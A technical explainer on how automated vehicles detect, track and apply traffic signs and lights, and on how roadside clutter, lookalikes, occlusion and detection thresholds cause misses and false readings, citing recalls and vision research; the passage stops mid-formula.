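# Roadside visual clutter and how automated vehicles read traffic signs and signals

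## How automated vehicles read signs and signals, and what counts as clutter

Traffic sign recognition is the vehicle function that finds traffic signs in camera images and identifies what they mean. Many cars use it to show the driver the current speed limit. Driverless taxis need it, and a similar function for traffic lights, to obey the rules of the road. Signs and signals share the roadside with billboards, shopfronts, parked vans, street lamps and many other official signs. Visual clutter is anything there that makes a relevant sign or signal harder to find, read or assign to the right road. A single item of clutter is a distractor, and one that resembles a sign or signal, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard, is a lookalike. Road engineers use the term "traffic control devices" for the real signs, signals and markings that a road authority places to direct traffic.

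### Driver assistance and automated driving

The consequences of a misread sign depend on how much of the driving the vehicle does. The usual scale of driving automation comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). Caltrans' *Traffic Control Device Considerations for Automated Vehicles* (2026), a part of California's traffic control manual, includes a short version.

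| Level | What the system does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | All of the driving |
| 1 | Steers, or controls speed | The rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The rest of the driving |
| 3 | All of the driving, within set conditions | Takes over on request |
| 4 | All of the driving, within set conditions, even if no human responds | Nothing |
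| 5 | All of the driving, wherever a human could drive | Nothing |

Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, and the human is responsible throughout. Levels 3 to 5 are automated driving systems. The "set conditions" are the system's operational design domain, which may restrict it to certain roads, areas, weather or hours.

The simplest sign-reading systems fall outside this scale because SAE International excludes systems that only inform or warn. A car that only displays "80" on the dashboard doesn't count as automated in this sense, even though its camera system does the same work as one that controls the car's speed. If the number is wrong, the driver can check the sign. A cruise control that adopts the number may change the car's speed before the driver notices the error. Robotaxi passengers can do even less to correct a mistake. Zoox's vehicles, which carry the public in San Francisco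 and Las Vegas, have no steering wheel or accelerator pedal, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Zoox launches its first robotaxi rides in L.A. County* (2026).

Automated vehicles can also carry detailed maps that include speed limits and signal positions. Vehicles with good maps still need to read signs and signals, because roads change between map updates and some of what a driver must obey, such as a lane closure or a red light, lasts only a night or a few seconds.

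The 2026 recalls by Waymo, the largest robotaxi operator in the United States, illustrate the need for automated vehicles to read the road on the spot, though they are not evidence about clutter. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, describes six events in Phoenix in April in which its vehicles did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. The recall covered nearly 3,900 vehicles, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. In November Waymo announced two more recalls, one over closed freeway lanes and one over intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. California had by then barred its vehicles from freeways, according to The Straits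 Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

### One speed limit sign, step by step

Suppose a car is travelling at 108 km/h, or 30 metres per second, and a sign ahead lowers the limit to 80 km/h. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (Lazar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from the chip maker Qualcomm that covers most of the steps between the image of such a sign and the driving decision.

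Cameras remain the main sensor because signs are small and carry their meaning in colour and symbol, according to *Road Infrastructure Perception for Autonomous Driving*, a survey by Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026). At 200 metres, a little under seven seconds away, the sign fills only about 10 by 10 pixels. Some vehicles add lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Sign faces are retroreflective (they return light towards its source), so they stand out in lidar data as they do in headlights. Adding lidar to the Qualcomm detector raised its average precision (a detection score between 0 and 1) from 0.62 to 0.65, and the score rose most for small signs.

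In detection, a neural network draws a box around each patch of the image that it scores as a sign. Classification then identifies the sign in each box. There can be many candidates. For *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled a worldwide dataset with 454 categories. Some candidates also look alike, since speed limit signs differ only in their digits. Lazar's team applies filters before classification. One sets aside boxes that are too blurred or hidden to read, or that show the back of a sign. Another marks signs that belong to a larger panel, such as a speed limit disc on an information board. It requires the small box to lie inside the large one, the two objects to be close enough in three dimensions to touch, and both to face the same way.

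A single image is weak evidence, so the system tracks the box from frame to frame. As the vehicle approaches, the sign moves and grows in the image, slowly at first and then very fast over the last tens of metres. Trackers that assume a constant speed across the image tend to lose the sign, so Lazar and colleagues run two predictors in parallel, one that assumes constant acceleration and one that allows the acceleration to change. Tracking fills in frames where the detector missed the sign and discards boxes that appear only briefly, as some false detections do.

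The car now has a stable reading of "80" and can compare it with the map. A match makes the reading safer to use. If the two disagree, the car needs a rule for handling the conflict, because either can be wrong. Billboards can't change the map, but they can cause a false reading, and the map may be older than the sign.

After reading a sign correctly, an automated vehicle must determine whether the sign is relevant to its own lane and route. A sign reading 80, for example, might belong to an exit ramp or a parallel road. The Qualcomm system requires a sign to face the car, be within 100 metres, and lie in or near the drivable area, which the system takes from the lane geometry in a map. A further classifier then checks whether the sign's content applies to the car's path.

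Deciding which signs apply is a weak step. Lazar's team first counted a sign as relevant if it stood within 5 metres of the nearest lane. This rule kept 89% of the signs that applied, but 46% of the signs it marked as relevant were not. Requiring the sign also to lie inside a polygon drawn from the lanes cut that share to 36%.

The last step is the driving decision, which depends on the level of automation. The car may display the speed limit, reset its cruise control or plan a slowdown. At 108 km/h, the 100-metre horizon leaves about 3.3 seconds for this.

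### The same steps for a traffic light

An automated vehicle reads a traffic light in much the same sequence of steps as a sign, except that the light's message changes. The system detects the signal head, tracks it, and then classifies its state as red, yellow, green, off, an arrow, or flashing. A single frame cannot show flashing, so the system has to judge the state over several frames. It can also filter out changes of state that a working signal would not produce. A map can record where the signal stands and which lane it governs, but not its current colour.

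Working out which signals apply to the vehicle gets hard at a large junction, where several signal heads may show different colours at once. In their survey, Zhao and colleagues found that most traffic light datasets do not link lights to lanes, and that most sign datasets treat each sign as an isolated object. Developers therefore have little public data for training or testing a system to do this.

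### Four errors and three ratios

A miss is a real sign or signal that the system fails to detect, like the ramp closure signs in Phoenix. A false detection is something the system wrongly reports as a sign or signal, such as a picture of a stop sign on a billboard. A wrong class error occurs when the system detects a real sign but mistakes it for a different one, such as reading a 60 sign as 80 because an overhead cable crosses its face.

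Mistakes about whether a sign applies to the vehicle are easier to overlook. *Retrieval-Based Interleaved Visual Chain-of-Thought in Real-World Driving Scenarios* (2025) includes a question about a driving scene with two speed limit signs, one above the other. The lower sign limits goods vehicles to 50 km/h, and the upper one limits all other vehicles to 70 km/h. A passenger car that slows to 50 km/h there may have read both numbers correctly but applied the wrong one.

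Testers summarise detection errors with three ratios. Take a drive past 100 real signs, on which the system finds 95 of them and also makes 10 false reports:

- Recall, the share of real signs found, is 95/100, or 95%.
- Precision, the share of reported signs that are real, is 95/(95 + 10), or about 90.5%.
- Miss ratio, which is one minus recall, is 5/100, or 5%.

These figures measure detection alone. Suppose the system gave 5 of the 95 detected signs the wrong class. If a report counts as correct only when it also gives the right class, recall drops to 90% and precision to 90/105, about 86%. Neither version measures errors in judging a sign's relevance, which need a separate count.

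A miss ratio also ignores false detections, so a system that reported a sign on every lamp post could still score a perfect zero if it found all the real signs. The ratio also depends on the scenes tested. Lazar and colleagues report a miss ratio of 0.49% over more than 2,500 hours of driving. On a separate set of scenes chosen for difficulty, with frequent occlusion and fast changes of viewpoint, their detector reached a recall of 73% and a precision of 66% on single images. Their full tracker raised these to 74% and 71%. A recall of 74% is a miss ratio of 26%, more than fifty times the 0.49% they report for general driving, so anyone comparing two systems needs to know which scenes each was tested on.

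### Three kinds of clutter

A useful division of clutter comes from research on human drivers. Jessica Edquist (2009), in *The Effects of Visual Clutter on Driving Performance*, a doctoral thesis at Monash University in Australia, defined a visually cluttered environment by its potential to impair the driving task. She then sorted the sources of clutter into three kinds:

- Situational clutter is other road users, including pedestrians and cyclists.
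- Designed clutter is the official signs, signals and markings.
- Built clutter is everything else, from buildings, poles and wires to shop signs and billboards.

Edquist tested the division by having 39 drivers rate ten-second daytime video clips of Melbourne roads. More clutter of any kind raised the ratings, but official signs had a smaller effect than traffic or buildings.

The categories apply to cameras better than the reasons behind them do. Some of Edquist's drivers dropped their clutter rating to the minimum when the car stopped at a red light, because nothing then demanded their attention, but a detector has the same image to process whether or not the car is moving.

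Situational clutter interferes with a camera mainly by blocking its view. A lorry in the next lane can hide a sign for the few seconds when the sign would be legible. A human driver also has to watch the lorry, which leaves less attention for the sign. A network that processes the whole image at once has no obvious equivalent to this loss of attention.

Designed clutter is an awkward case because every item is genuine. A system that detects all the signs at a complicated junction has done well on recall and precision, but it must still pick out the one or two that apply to it. The main risk from too many official signs is therefore probably that an automated vehicle will misjudge which ones apply. Caltrans's general advice to road agencies includes removing extraneous devices.

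Built clutter, more than other kinds, affects people and cameras differently. A billboard with a face and a slogan may hold a driver's gaze without affecting a sign detector. A small round logo that no driver would notice may cause the detector to register a sign that isn't there. Buildings and shopfronts also make up much of the background from which a detector must pick out the sign.

It is hard to establish how much that background matters on ordinary roads. Lazar and colleagues found a miss ratio of 0.67% by day and 0.17% at night, and they attribute the higher daytime figure mainly to detailed backgrounds that partly camouflage signs. They also cite higher speeds by day and warn that annotators have trouble confirming distant signs in the dark, which would make the night figure too low. The miss ratio was 0.32% in cities and 1.16% on highways, which does not fit the clutter explanation,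 since city streets presumably have far more clutter. However, slower driving in cities gives the system more frames of each sign, and this may well outweigh any effect of the background. The team did not vary clutter while holding speed and light constant, so the gap between day and night is at most a hint that clutter causes misses.

### Causes that are not clutter

It is easy to blame clutter when a system misreads a sign for another reason. One way to check whether clutter caused an error is to imagine the scene with the same sign, lighting and weather but without the other objects. If the system would still misread the sign, clutter did not cause the error.

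Bad weather degrades the whole image. Fog reduces contrast and range, and its droplets also scatter lidar pulses. In the Qualcomm data, the miss ratio was 0.52% in clear weather, 0.72% in fog and 0.27% in heavy snow. Lazar and colleagues attribute the low ratio in snow to slower driving, so the weather figures need the same caution as those for day and night.

Wear and fading are faults in the sign face, and maintenance fixes them. On electronic signs, the display's refresh rate can interfere with what the camera records. Caltrans lists refresh rates among the known difficulties for driving automation.

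Occlusion can be classed as either degraded input or clutter. Zhao and colleagues group it with blur and other degradation as "low-clarity" input in their sign dataset. But a van parked in front of a sign is an object in the scene, so it is clutter by the definition above. Either way, scores on that dataset are little help in judging the effect of a sign's surroundings, because its images are cropped to the sign area.

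Deliberate tampering, such as putting stickers on a stop sign to fool a classifier, can produce the same four errors. Testers can sample ordinary roads to estimate how often these errors happen by accident, for example because a shop owner hangs up a round red logo. Sampling would not give a reliable estimate for tampering, because an attacker can search for the pattern that does the most harm and try again after the manufacturer has fixed the first weakness.

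## How clutter makes a vision system miss, misread or invent a sign

A sign detector converts the camera image into a coarser grid of numbers, the feature map, and looks for signs in that grid. Small filters slide over the image and respond to simple patterns such as an edge or a patch of red. Later layers combine those responses into larger patterns, such as a ring around a digit. The network usually shrinks the grid between layers, often by pooling, which keeps only the strongest response in each small neighbourhood. The stride of a feature map is the distance in image pixels from one cell to the next. At a stride of 16, two objects less than 16 pixels apart can fall in the same cell or adjoining ones.

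### Crowding: when neighbouring features merge

An object close to a sign can stop a network from reading the sign correctly, even without covering any part of it. Pooling mixes the features of the two, and the network then has to classify the mixture. Psychologists call a similar effect in people crowding. A letter that someone can read out of the corner of the eye becomes unreadable when other letters ("flankers") are beside it.

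In *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?* (2017), Volokitin, Roig and Poggio trained small networks on images that each held one handwritten even digit. They then tested the networks on images that also held one or two flankers, which were odd digits, printed letters or handwritten characters from another dataset. The researchers shrank each image from 1,920 pixels wide to 60 before giving it to the network, so a digit that had been 120 pixels across ended up about 4 pixels wide, less than half the width of a road sign at 200 metres.

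The paper plots its accuracies as curves rather than listing them, but the pattern is consistent. Accuracy dropped when flankers appeared and dropped further as they moved closer. A pair of flankers reduced accuracy at least as much as one. Odd digits reduced it slightly more than the unfamiliar characters did, which Volokitin and colleagues attribute to the digits' resemblance to the targets. Printed letters reduced it most, although they look less like handwritten digits. About 40% of the letters' pixels were white, against 20% for the other two sets, and the extra edges activated more of the network's filters.

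Training on crowded images helped only with the arrangement in those images. Networks trained with two flankers 120 pixels from the target did better on that layout than on lone digits, but they did worse than on lone digits when the flankers were 240 pixels away.

Lonnqvist, Clarke and Chakravarthi (2019), in *Crowding in humans is unlike that in convolutional neural networks*, doubted that such small networks could settle the question and tested three established ones. They trained each network to recognise eight letters, each shown alone in an image 224 pixels wide. They then added a flanker at one of 20 positions around the target, 25 to 45 pixels away, centre to centre. SimpleNet, a variant of the 2012 network AlexNet, identified 97.0% of letters shown alone but at most 35% of those with one flanker. Moving the flanker farther away hardly helped. By extrapolation, it would have had to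 be 218 pixels away, almost the full width of the image, to leave accuracy unaffected.

DenseNet-121, a much deeper network, performed far better. It identified 96.1% of lone letters. With one flanker, it identified about 89% when the flanker was in the lower half of the area around the target and 95% when it was in the upper half. Paired flankers lowered its accuracy more than single ones did at every distance.

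When the networks misidentified a letter, they named the flanker hardly more often than any other letter. If the same holds on roads, an advertisement beside an 80 sign would tend to make the system miss the sign or assign it an arbitrary wrong class, and the system would seldom read the advertisement instead. Lonnqvist and colleagues also found no consistent benefit when target and flanker differed in colour, although resemblance did matter in the 2017 study. Neither result supports treating an advertisement as harmless because its colours differ from the sign's.

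These are small or old networks working on simple images, and each gives one label to a whole picture. A sign detector labels each box separately, which ought to reduce the merging. *Foveated Probes Recover Localized Binding Information in Vision Foundation Models* (Michalkiewicz, Baktashmotlagh and Balakrishnan, 2026) suggests how much that difference matters. It tested a pretrained vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with the others. The test left the transformer unchanged and varied only how its 729 patch descriptions were combined into an answer. The task was to name the colour and shape of one 14-pixel target among 10 to 50 distractors. The system scored only if it was right both on an image and on a copy with a different target.

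When the target appeared alone, every way of combining the patches gave at least 99.6% accuracy on single images. With distractors, a plain average over all patches scored 3.5% on the paired test, where guessing gives 2.8%, while a learned weighting that favoured a few patches scored 93.5%. Most of the gap arises because a 14-pixel object touches only one to four of the 729 patches. A change to the target therefore moves the average by at most 4/729, or about 0.5%, of the change in those patches, and every distractor also affects the average.

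The transformer had therefore kept the information, and the averaging lost it. Conventional detectors keep locations separate and should resemble the weighted version. Driving models that compress a whole scene into a short description before answering are probably more likely to lose information this way. Selecting the right patches doesn't fully solve the problem either. On real photographs with two objects of the same kind, the weighting raised the paired score only from about 4% to 17%, and to 33% when the researchers supplied the target's location. Noisy colour labels account for part of that shortfall. *Anchors That Move Without Collapsing* (2026) reports that, in a test with one object among eight fragments of other pictures, a learned importance map picked out all the image content, including the distractors, and ignored only the empty background.

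*FSD V2* (2023) also measured crowding on real roads, though for pedestrians in lidar data. It counts a pedestrian as crowded if another stands within 2 metres. An earlier version of the detector, which grouped points into objects by a hand-made procedure, completely merged 6.9% of crowded pedestrians with a neighbour. Its average precision was 71.9 for crowded pedestrians and 75.1 for the rest. A redesign without that procedure raised the scores to 76.7 and 76.8. The effect of crowding therefore depends heavily on the detector's design, and a good design can nearly remove it. None of these experiments put an advertisement next to a road sign, so we can still only guess how large the effect is on current sign detectors.

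### A sign one metre from an advertisement

Whether features merge on a real road depends first on how many pixels separate the two objects. An object's size in the image is the camera's focal length, in pixels, times the object's real size, divided by its distance. If a sign 0.75 metres wide covers 10 pixels at 200 metres, the focal length is 10 × 200 / 0.75, or about 2,670 pixels. At that distance, a 1-metre gap between the sign and an advertisement beside it would cover about 13 pixels.

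| Distance | Sign width | Gap | Gap in cells, stride 16 | Stride 8 | Stride 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 10 px | 13 px | 0.8 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| 100 m | 20 px | 27 px | 1.7 | 3.3 | 6.7 |
| 50 m | 40 px | 53 px | 3.3 | 6.7 | 13.3 |

At 100 metres and stride 16, the gap is under two cells wide, so there may be no cell containing only the background between the two objects. At 50 metres there are at least two such cells. A car at 108 km/h covers those 50 metres in 1.7 seconds. If the system halves the image resolution to save computing time, every figure in the table also halves.

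A finer feature map puts more cells across the gap. Halving the stride doubles that number, but it also quadruples the total number of cells the network has to process. The separation may still not be clean, because each cell draws on an area of the image wider than itself. Fine maps also come from early layers, which capture edges and colours better than whole symbols, so designers usually combine them with coarser maps.

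Traffic light researchers ran into the limit early because lights are small. *Traffic Light Recognition using Convolutional Neural Networks* (Pavlitska, Lambing and colleagues, 2023) describes an analysis of one popular network whose feature maps could not guarantee detecting objects 5 pixels wide. Other teams in the survey used a finer grid or removed a pooling layer. For the same reason, *TLD-READY* (Polley, Pavlitska and colleagues, 2024) added a map from an early stage of the network to a standard detector.

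Size still affects detection in newer systems. Lazar and colleagues' detector had an average precision of 0.51 for objects under 32 by 32 pixels, 0.80 for medium ones and 0.90 for those over 96 by 96. In the example above, the sign counts as small until the car is about 60 metres away.

### Weak contrast with the background

The first filters in a network respond to differences between neighbouring pixels, so a sign whose colours match its background produces a weak response along its outline. For example, if a filter subtracts the brightness on one side of an edge from that on the other, a white sign face of brightness 200 gives a response of 140 against a dark hedge of brightness 60, but only 20 against a pale wall of brightness 180. Later layers then have little evidence of a disc or a triangle, so the detector gives the sign's bounding box a low score and usually misses the sign.

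The contrast inside the sign, between rim, face and digits, does not depend on the wall. It helps less at long range, because a rim one tenth as wide as the sign is only one pixel wide at 200 metres, and pooling soon merges that pixel with its neighbours. A busy background causes the opposite problem, because it produces strong responses everywhere and the sign's outline is only one of many. The printed letters in the 2017 crowding study probably interfered with recognition in this way.

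There is little evidence that weak contrast causes many misses on real roads. Lazar and colleagues attributed their higher daytime miss ratio to camouflaging backgrounds but did not measure contrast. A proper test would compare misses before and after repainting the wall behind a sign, with everything else unchanged.

### Learned dependence on context

Detectors learn from photographs in which objects mostly appear in their usual surroundings, and ordinary training doesn't force them to rely on the object alone. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) measured how much five detectors depend on those surroundings by cutting objects out of photographs from COCO, a standard collection of everyday scenes, and placing them on other real backgrounds. Misses rose by 90% for the least affected detector and by 227% for the most affected. A detector that had missed 10 objects in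 100 would miss 19 after the smaller increase and about 33 after the larger.

The detectors missed most of the lost objects because they proposed no well-placed box for them, rather than because they gave them a lower score. In the fifth of cases where object and background matched worst, the share of objects with any well-placed box fell by 22.5%, while the average score of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%.

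In unaltered photographs, the detectors missed 29% to 66% more objects in the least typical settings than in moderately typical ones, and 8% to 23% more in the most typical. Zlotnikov and colleagues suggest that detectors learn a narrow range of lighting, scale and position in familiar scenes. Unaltered photographs also differ in ways other than how typical the setting is, so the experiment with swapped backgrounds is better evidence of cause.

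The researchers placed vehicles, animals, furniture and similar objects against new backgrounds that contained no other detectable objects, so the test changed the surroundings without adding distractors. A detector that relies on surroundings is most likely to get road signs wrong when they are in unusual places, such as a temporary speed limit on a trailer or a stop sign in front of a shop window. This reliance could also contribute to false detections, since a red disc advertising a pub has the same surroundings as a real sign if it is on a pole beside a road.

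### Lookalikes

A picture of a sign can cause a false detection because it has the same features that the detector learned to recognise in real signs. A stop sign on a billboard, for example, can match a real one in colour, outline and lettering, and cars on public roads have made this mistake. The clues that could distinguish the two are outside the shape itself, in the post, the height above the road and the edge of the poster. A network will learn to use these clues only if its training data includes enough lookalikes that are not labelled as signs.

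*Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning* (2025) presents a dataset from Indian roads that includes a class for billboards and other large advertising boards, which it describes as absent from current datasets. An unlabelled billboard still counts as background during training, so detectors get some practice at rejecting it. But without the label, developers cannot easily count how many false detections come from billboards.

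Geometric checks don't catch every case. Lazar and colleagues' test for signs on larger panels would treat a stop sign printed on a billboard like a real speed limit disc on an information board, if the system has registered the billboard as a panel. If it hasn't, the system treats the printed sign as free-standing. Lidar has distractors too, since metal barriers, like signs, reflect laser pulses strongly.

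### Partial occlusion

An obstruction often leaves enough of a sign visible for the system to detect it but hides the part that distinguishes one class from another. The typical error is to assign the wrong class, such as reading 60 as 80, because a 6 and an 8 differ mainly in a short stroke at the upper right. When the obstruction covers most of the sign, the system misses it.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Noe, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) showed four systems, all built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 30 British signs with between 10% and 100% of each sign visible, and asked the systems to explain them. A language model graded the 4,680 answers from 0 to 10. With the whole sign visible, 60% of answers scored above 7. That share fell to 44% with 80% of the sign visible, 28% with half visible and under 8% with 30% visible. Between full and half visibility, quality fell faster when a block covered a random part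 of the sign than when the sign was covered from the bottom up, because the important text or symbol was often at the top.

A second, stricter judge checked whether each answer meant the same as a reference description. It rejected 22% of the high-scoring answers about fully visible signs and 63% of those about signs that were only 30% visible. The systems had filled in the missing part with something plausible. The percentages do not transfer to a car, because GPT-4o is an old model and was never a dedicated sign reader. But any system that uses a general vision-language model is worth testing for the same tendency to fill in a partly hidden sign and confidently give a wrong answer.

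### Several valid signs for one lane

Even a perfect detector can give the driving software three correctly read speed limits, two of which apply to other lanes. A gantry with four signs over four lanes has 16 possible pairings of sign and lane.

Lazar and colleagues point out that a single image is not enough to tell whether an object is small and close or large and far away. With the camera in the example, a 0.75-metre sign at 100 metres and a 1.5-metre sign at 200 metres both cover 20 pixels. If the larger sign belongs to an exit further on, the car needs lidar, a map or several frames to place it there.

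Some test designers now examine such errors separately. *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) sets separate tasks for matching signs to lanes, matching lights to lanes, and finding a given lane's speed limits. Zhao and colleagues also treat lane-level association as necessary for reading signs and signals. Their survey excludes roadside clutter except where it gives useful context, so it does not connect clutter with lane-level association.

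### What is different about traffic lights

A traffic light gives a network less visual information than a sign. In the example camera, a lamp 0.3 metres across is 8 pixels wide at 100 metres, which is half the width of a feature-map cell at stride 16. At night the dark housing, which gives the signal its shape, may disappear and leave only a coloured spot.

A vision system can mistake other coloured lights on a street for traffic signals. Wu, Amenta and colleagues (2023), in *aUToLights*, list brake lights, stray reflections and pedestrian crossing signals as sources of false detections for older methods, many of which searched for patches of the right colour. Shop lighting presumably causes them too, since a red neon tube or a green pharmacy cross has much the same colour as a signal. *Fourier Domain Adaptation for Traffic Light Detection in Adverse Weather* (2024) notes that one earlier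 method for night-time and distant lights fails in complex areas with many similar objects. Roadside lights and reflective signs are themselves clutter for the system in *ProvRain* (2025), which finds other vehicles at night by their lamps.

Learned detectors do better but still make mistakes. Polley and colleagues trained one on a large German dataset and tested it on ten drives in Karlsruhe. It nearly always got the colour of a signal right, but it produced many false detections, especially where no traffic light was in view. They did not record which objects caused these false detections. Clutter may not be the main cause. The detector's score on images from these drives rose from 0.28 to 0.96 after further training on 9,000 of the team's own images, which suggests that a new camera and unfamiliar signal types explain many of the errors.

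Pedestrian signals are real traffic control devices, but drivers must not follow them. Polley and colleagues left pedestrian, cyclist and tram signals out of their classes. They note that an earlier study on the same dataset excluded false detections on pedestrian and tram signals from its results. Such a score omits errors caused by pedestrian signals, which stand at many urban junctions.

Checking for a light in several frames removes some false detections. Wu and colleagues' tracker accepts a light that is missing from its map after two consecutive detections, on the assumption that false detections are sparse and seldom recur in the same place. This rule suits flickering reflections, but it can accept a lit shop sign or the brake lights of a lorry in the queue ahead, which hardly move in the image while both vehicles wait.

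A vision system can also follow a real signal that is meant for other traffic. One image can show lights at two junctions, and the car needs the distance to each light to know which comes first. Within a single junction, the largest and highest light often governs another lane, so Polley and colleagues reject the rule of obeying it. Their method finds the arrows painted on the road, decides which belong to the car's lane and matches them to the arrows on the signals. The decision about painted arrows was right 96% of the time on the dataset. If errors were independent, the method would get every arrow right at about 85% of junctions with four arrows. On their own drives, the team called the results of this step insufficient. When traffic hides the painted arrows, the system relies on earlier detections.

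### The detection threshold, and why distractors make it harder to set

A detector scores every candidate box between 0 and 1 and discards those below a threshold that developers choose. Lowering the threshold keeps more faint or half-hidden signs but also lets in more distractors. If the detector finds a share *r* of real signs and accepts a share *q* of distractors, and there are *n* distractors for every real sign, precision is *r* / (*r* + *nq*). The values of *r* and *q* in this table are invented to show the effect.

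| Threshold | Real signs found | Distractors accepted | Precision, 2 distractors per sign | Precision, 20 distractors per sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 98% | 5% | 91% | 49% |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 98% | 83% |
| High | 85% | 0.2% | 99.5% | 96% |

A developer who wants at least 95% precision can use the medium threshold on the quiet road and miss 5% of signs. The busy street requires the high threshold, which misses 15%, because the detector has ten times as many chances to be wrong there, even though it judges each object equally well. Results on a real busy street are likely to be worse, because crowding, weak contrast and occlusion also lower the scores of real signs, so fewer clear any given threshold.

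Published scores can hide the trade-off between missing real signs and detecting false ones. Polley and colleagues computed average precision with a confidence threshold of 0.001 and up to 300 detections per image, which is normal for that measure but far too permissive for a car. A buyer would need to know the recall and precision at the threshold the vehicle uses.

Later stages of processing can change the balance between false detections and misses. *ProvRain* starts with a permissive search for anything that resembles a lamp, then uses a second classifier to separate headlights and tail lights from artefacts. In tests by Lazar and colleagues, two standard trackers raised precision by 4 and 6 percentage points over single images but lowered recall by 5 and 4. Lowering the threshold for accepting a detection doesn't recover every missed sign. When Zlotnikov and colleagues tried it on objects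 with swapped backgrounds, they recovered only part of the lost recall, because the detector had produced no box for many of those objects.

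## Measuring clutter and testing its effect

To show whether clutter harms a particular system, a tester needs a way to measure how cluttered a scene is and a test in which only the clutter changes. Psychologists developed most existing measures to predict how long people take to find things. These measures are a reasonable place to start, but they may not predict a camera system's errors.

### Measures built for people

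The most direct way to measure clutter is to ask people. Edquist had 54 drivers rate the clutter in 16 pairs of road photographs by marking each photograph on a line from very low to very high. She made most of the pairs by adding or removing one kind of object in Photoshop. Billboards raised the rating in six of eight pairs. The two exceptions may be due to the order of the photographs, which was the same for everyone. At least one of the billboard-free versions came right after a very quiet rural scene and probably looked busier by contrast. Ratings differed much more clearly when the same cluster of signs stood in front of a shopping strip in one photograph and a residential street in the other. *Visual clutter in road environments* (2008), from the same research centre, presents a method for assessing the clutter in a road scene and is written for road engineers.

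Every new set of scenes needs a panel of people to rate it, and panels can use the scale differently. Edquist's experienced drivers used a wider range of the scale than her novices did. In *Measuring visual clutter*, Rosenholtz, Li and Nakano (2007) tested three measures that a computer can calculate from any image.

Edge density is the simplest measure of clutter. An edge detector marks each pixel where brightness changes sharply, and the score is the fraction of pixels marked. The score doesn't depend on what the edges belong to, so a leafy tree can score higher than a billboard. The detector also misses boundaries between colours of equal brightness.

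Subband entropy treats clutter as information, so an image that is hard to compress scores high. The program separates lightness from colour, filters each channel at several scales and orientations, and sorts each filter's responses into bins. The entropy of one filter's responses is

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of responses in each bin. If all the responses fall in one bin, *H* is 0 bits, and if they spread evenly over 16 bins, it is 4. The final score is an average over the filters. Entropy takes no account of meaning, so pure random noise gets a very high score although it contains nothing that anyone could mistake for a sign.

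Feature congestion starts from an analogy: the more cluttered a scene is, the harder it is to add an item that would reliably draw attention. The calculation has four steps:

1. Map the colour, brightness contrast and edge orientation of the image at several scales.
2. Measure how much each feature varies in the neighbourhood of every pixel, and keep the largest value across the scales.
3. Add the three resulting maps, with a weight for each.
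4. Average the combined map over the image.

Of the three measures, only this one responds to variety of colour, which matters to people according to one of Rosenholtz and colleagues' experiments. Like the others, it doesn't account for what the viewer is looking for, so a single red disc on a plain wall adds little to the score even if it is the only object in the street that resembles the target.

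The extra work does not always give better results. Yu, Samaras and Zelinsky (2014) review the comparisons in *Modeling visual clutter perception using proto-object segmentation*. When people searched maps, edge density correlated with search time at 0.83 and feature congestion at 0.75. In a second experiment, which measured how much contrast people needed to find a target, feature congestion did better, at 0.93 against 0.83 for edge density. Two later studies with realistic scenes found edge density at least as good as feature congestion. Yu and colleagues' own measure merges neighbouring patches of similar colour and counts the regions that remain. Its ranking of 90 photographs correlated at 0.81 with a ranking by human observers, a higher correlation than that for a count of the actual objects.

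Semizer, Gopu and Weiss note in *Visual clutter* (2026) that most such models capture different aspects of clutter, so two of them can rank the same two junctions in opposite orders. Calculating several measures takes little work. Rosenholtz's team published MATLAB code for two of its measures as *Feature Congestion and Subband Entropy measures of visual clutter* (2007), and edge density can be calculated in two lines of code.

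### Why these measures may not predict machine errors

Much of the harm that clutter does to people's visual search depends on where they are looking. Deza and Eckstein (2016), in *Can Peripheral Representations Improve Clutter Metrics on Complex Scenes?*, asked 13 viewers to keep their eyes on a fixed point and report whether an aerial scene contained a person, who could be 1 to 15 degrees away from that point. The feature congestion of the whole image correlated only weakly with how often viewers found the person (*r* = −0.19). Multiplying the score by a factor for the detail lost away from the centre of gaze strengthened the correlation to −0.82. Some of that gain was inevitable, since the original score is the same wherever the viewer looks and people miss more at the edge of their vision. A fixed camera has no centre of gaze, so this factor has no counterpart in a car.

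Crowding also differs between people and neural networks. In people, a neighbouring object usually stops interfering once its distance from the target exceeds half the target's distance from the point of gaze, whatever the size of the objects. The networks that Lonnqvist and colleagues tested did not follow this rule. With paired flankers, they did worst when the flankers lay along one particular diagonal of the image, a pattern not expected from human data.

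Whole-image scores also hardly change when a single distractor appears. In a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel image from the camera in the earlier example, a poster 3 metres wide and 2 metres high, 50 metres away, covers about 160 by 107 pixels, or 0.8% of the image. If 20% of the poster's pixels are edges, compared with 5% for the wall behind it, the poster raises the edge density of the whole image by about 0.12 percentage points, a smaller change than a passing tree would cause.

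There seems to be no published study that correlates a clutter measure with the errors of a traffic sign or signal detector. The closest work is on other objects. Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026), in *SortWaste*, filmed rubbish on a conveyor belt in Portugal and gave each frame a score:

ClutterScore = 0.20 *H*c + 0.32 *N* + 0.15 *H*s + 0.33 *O*

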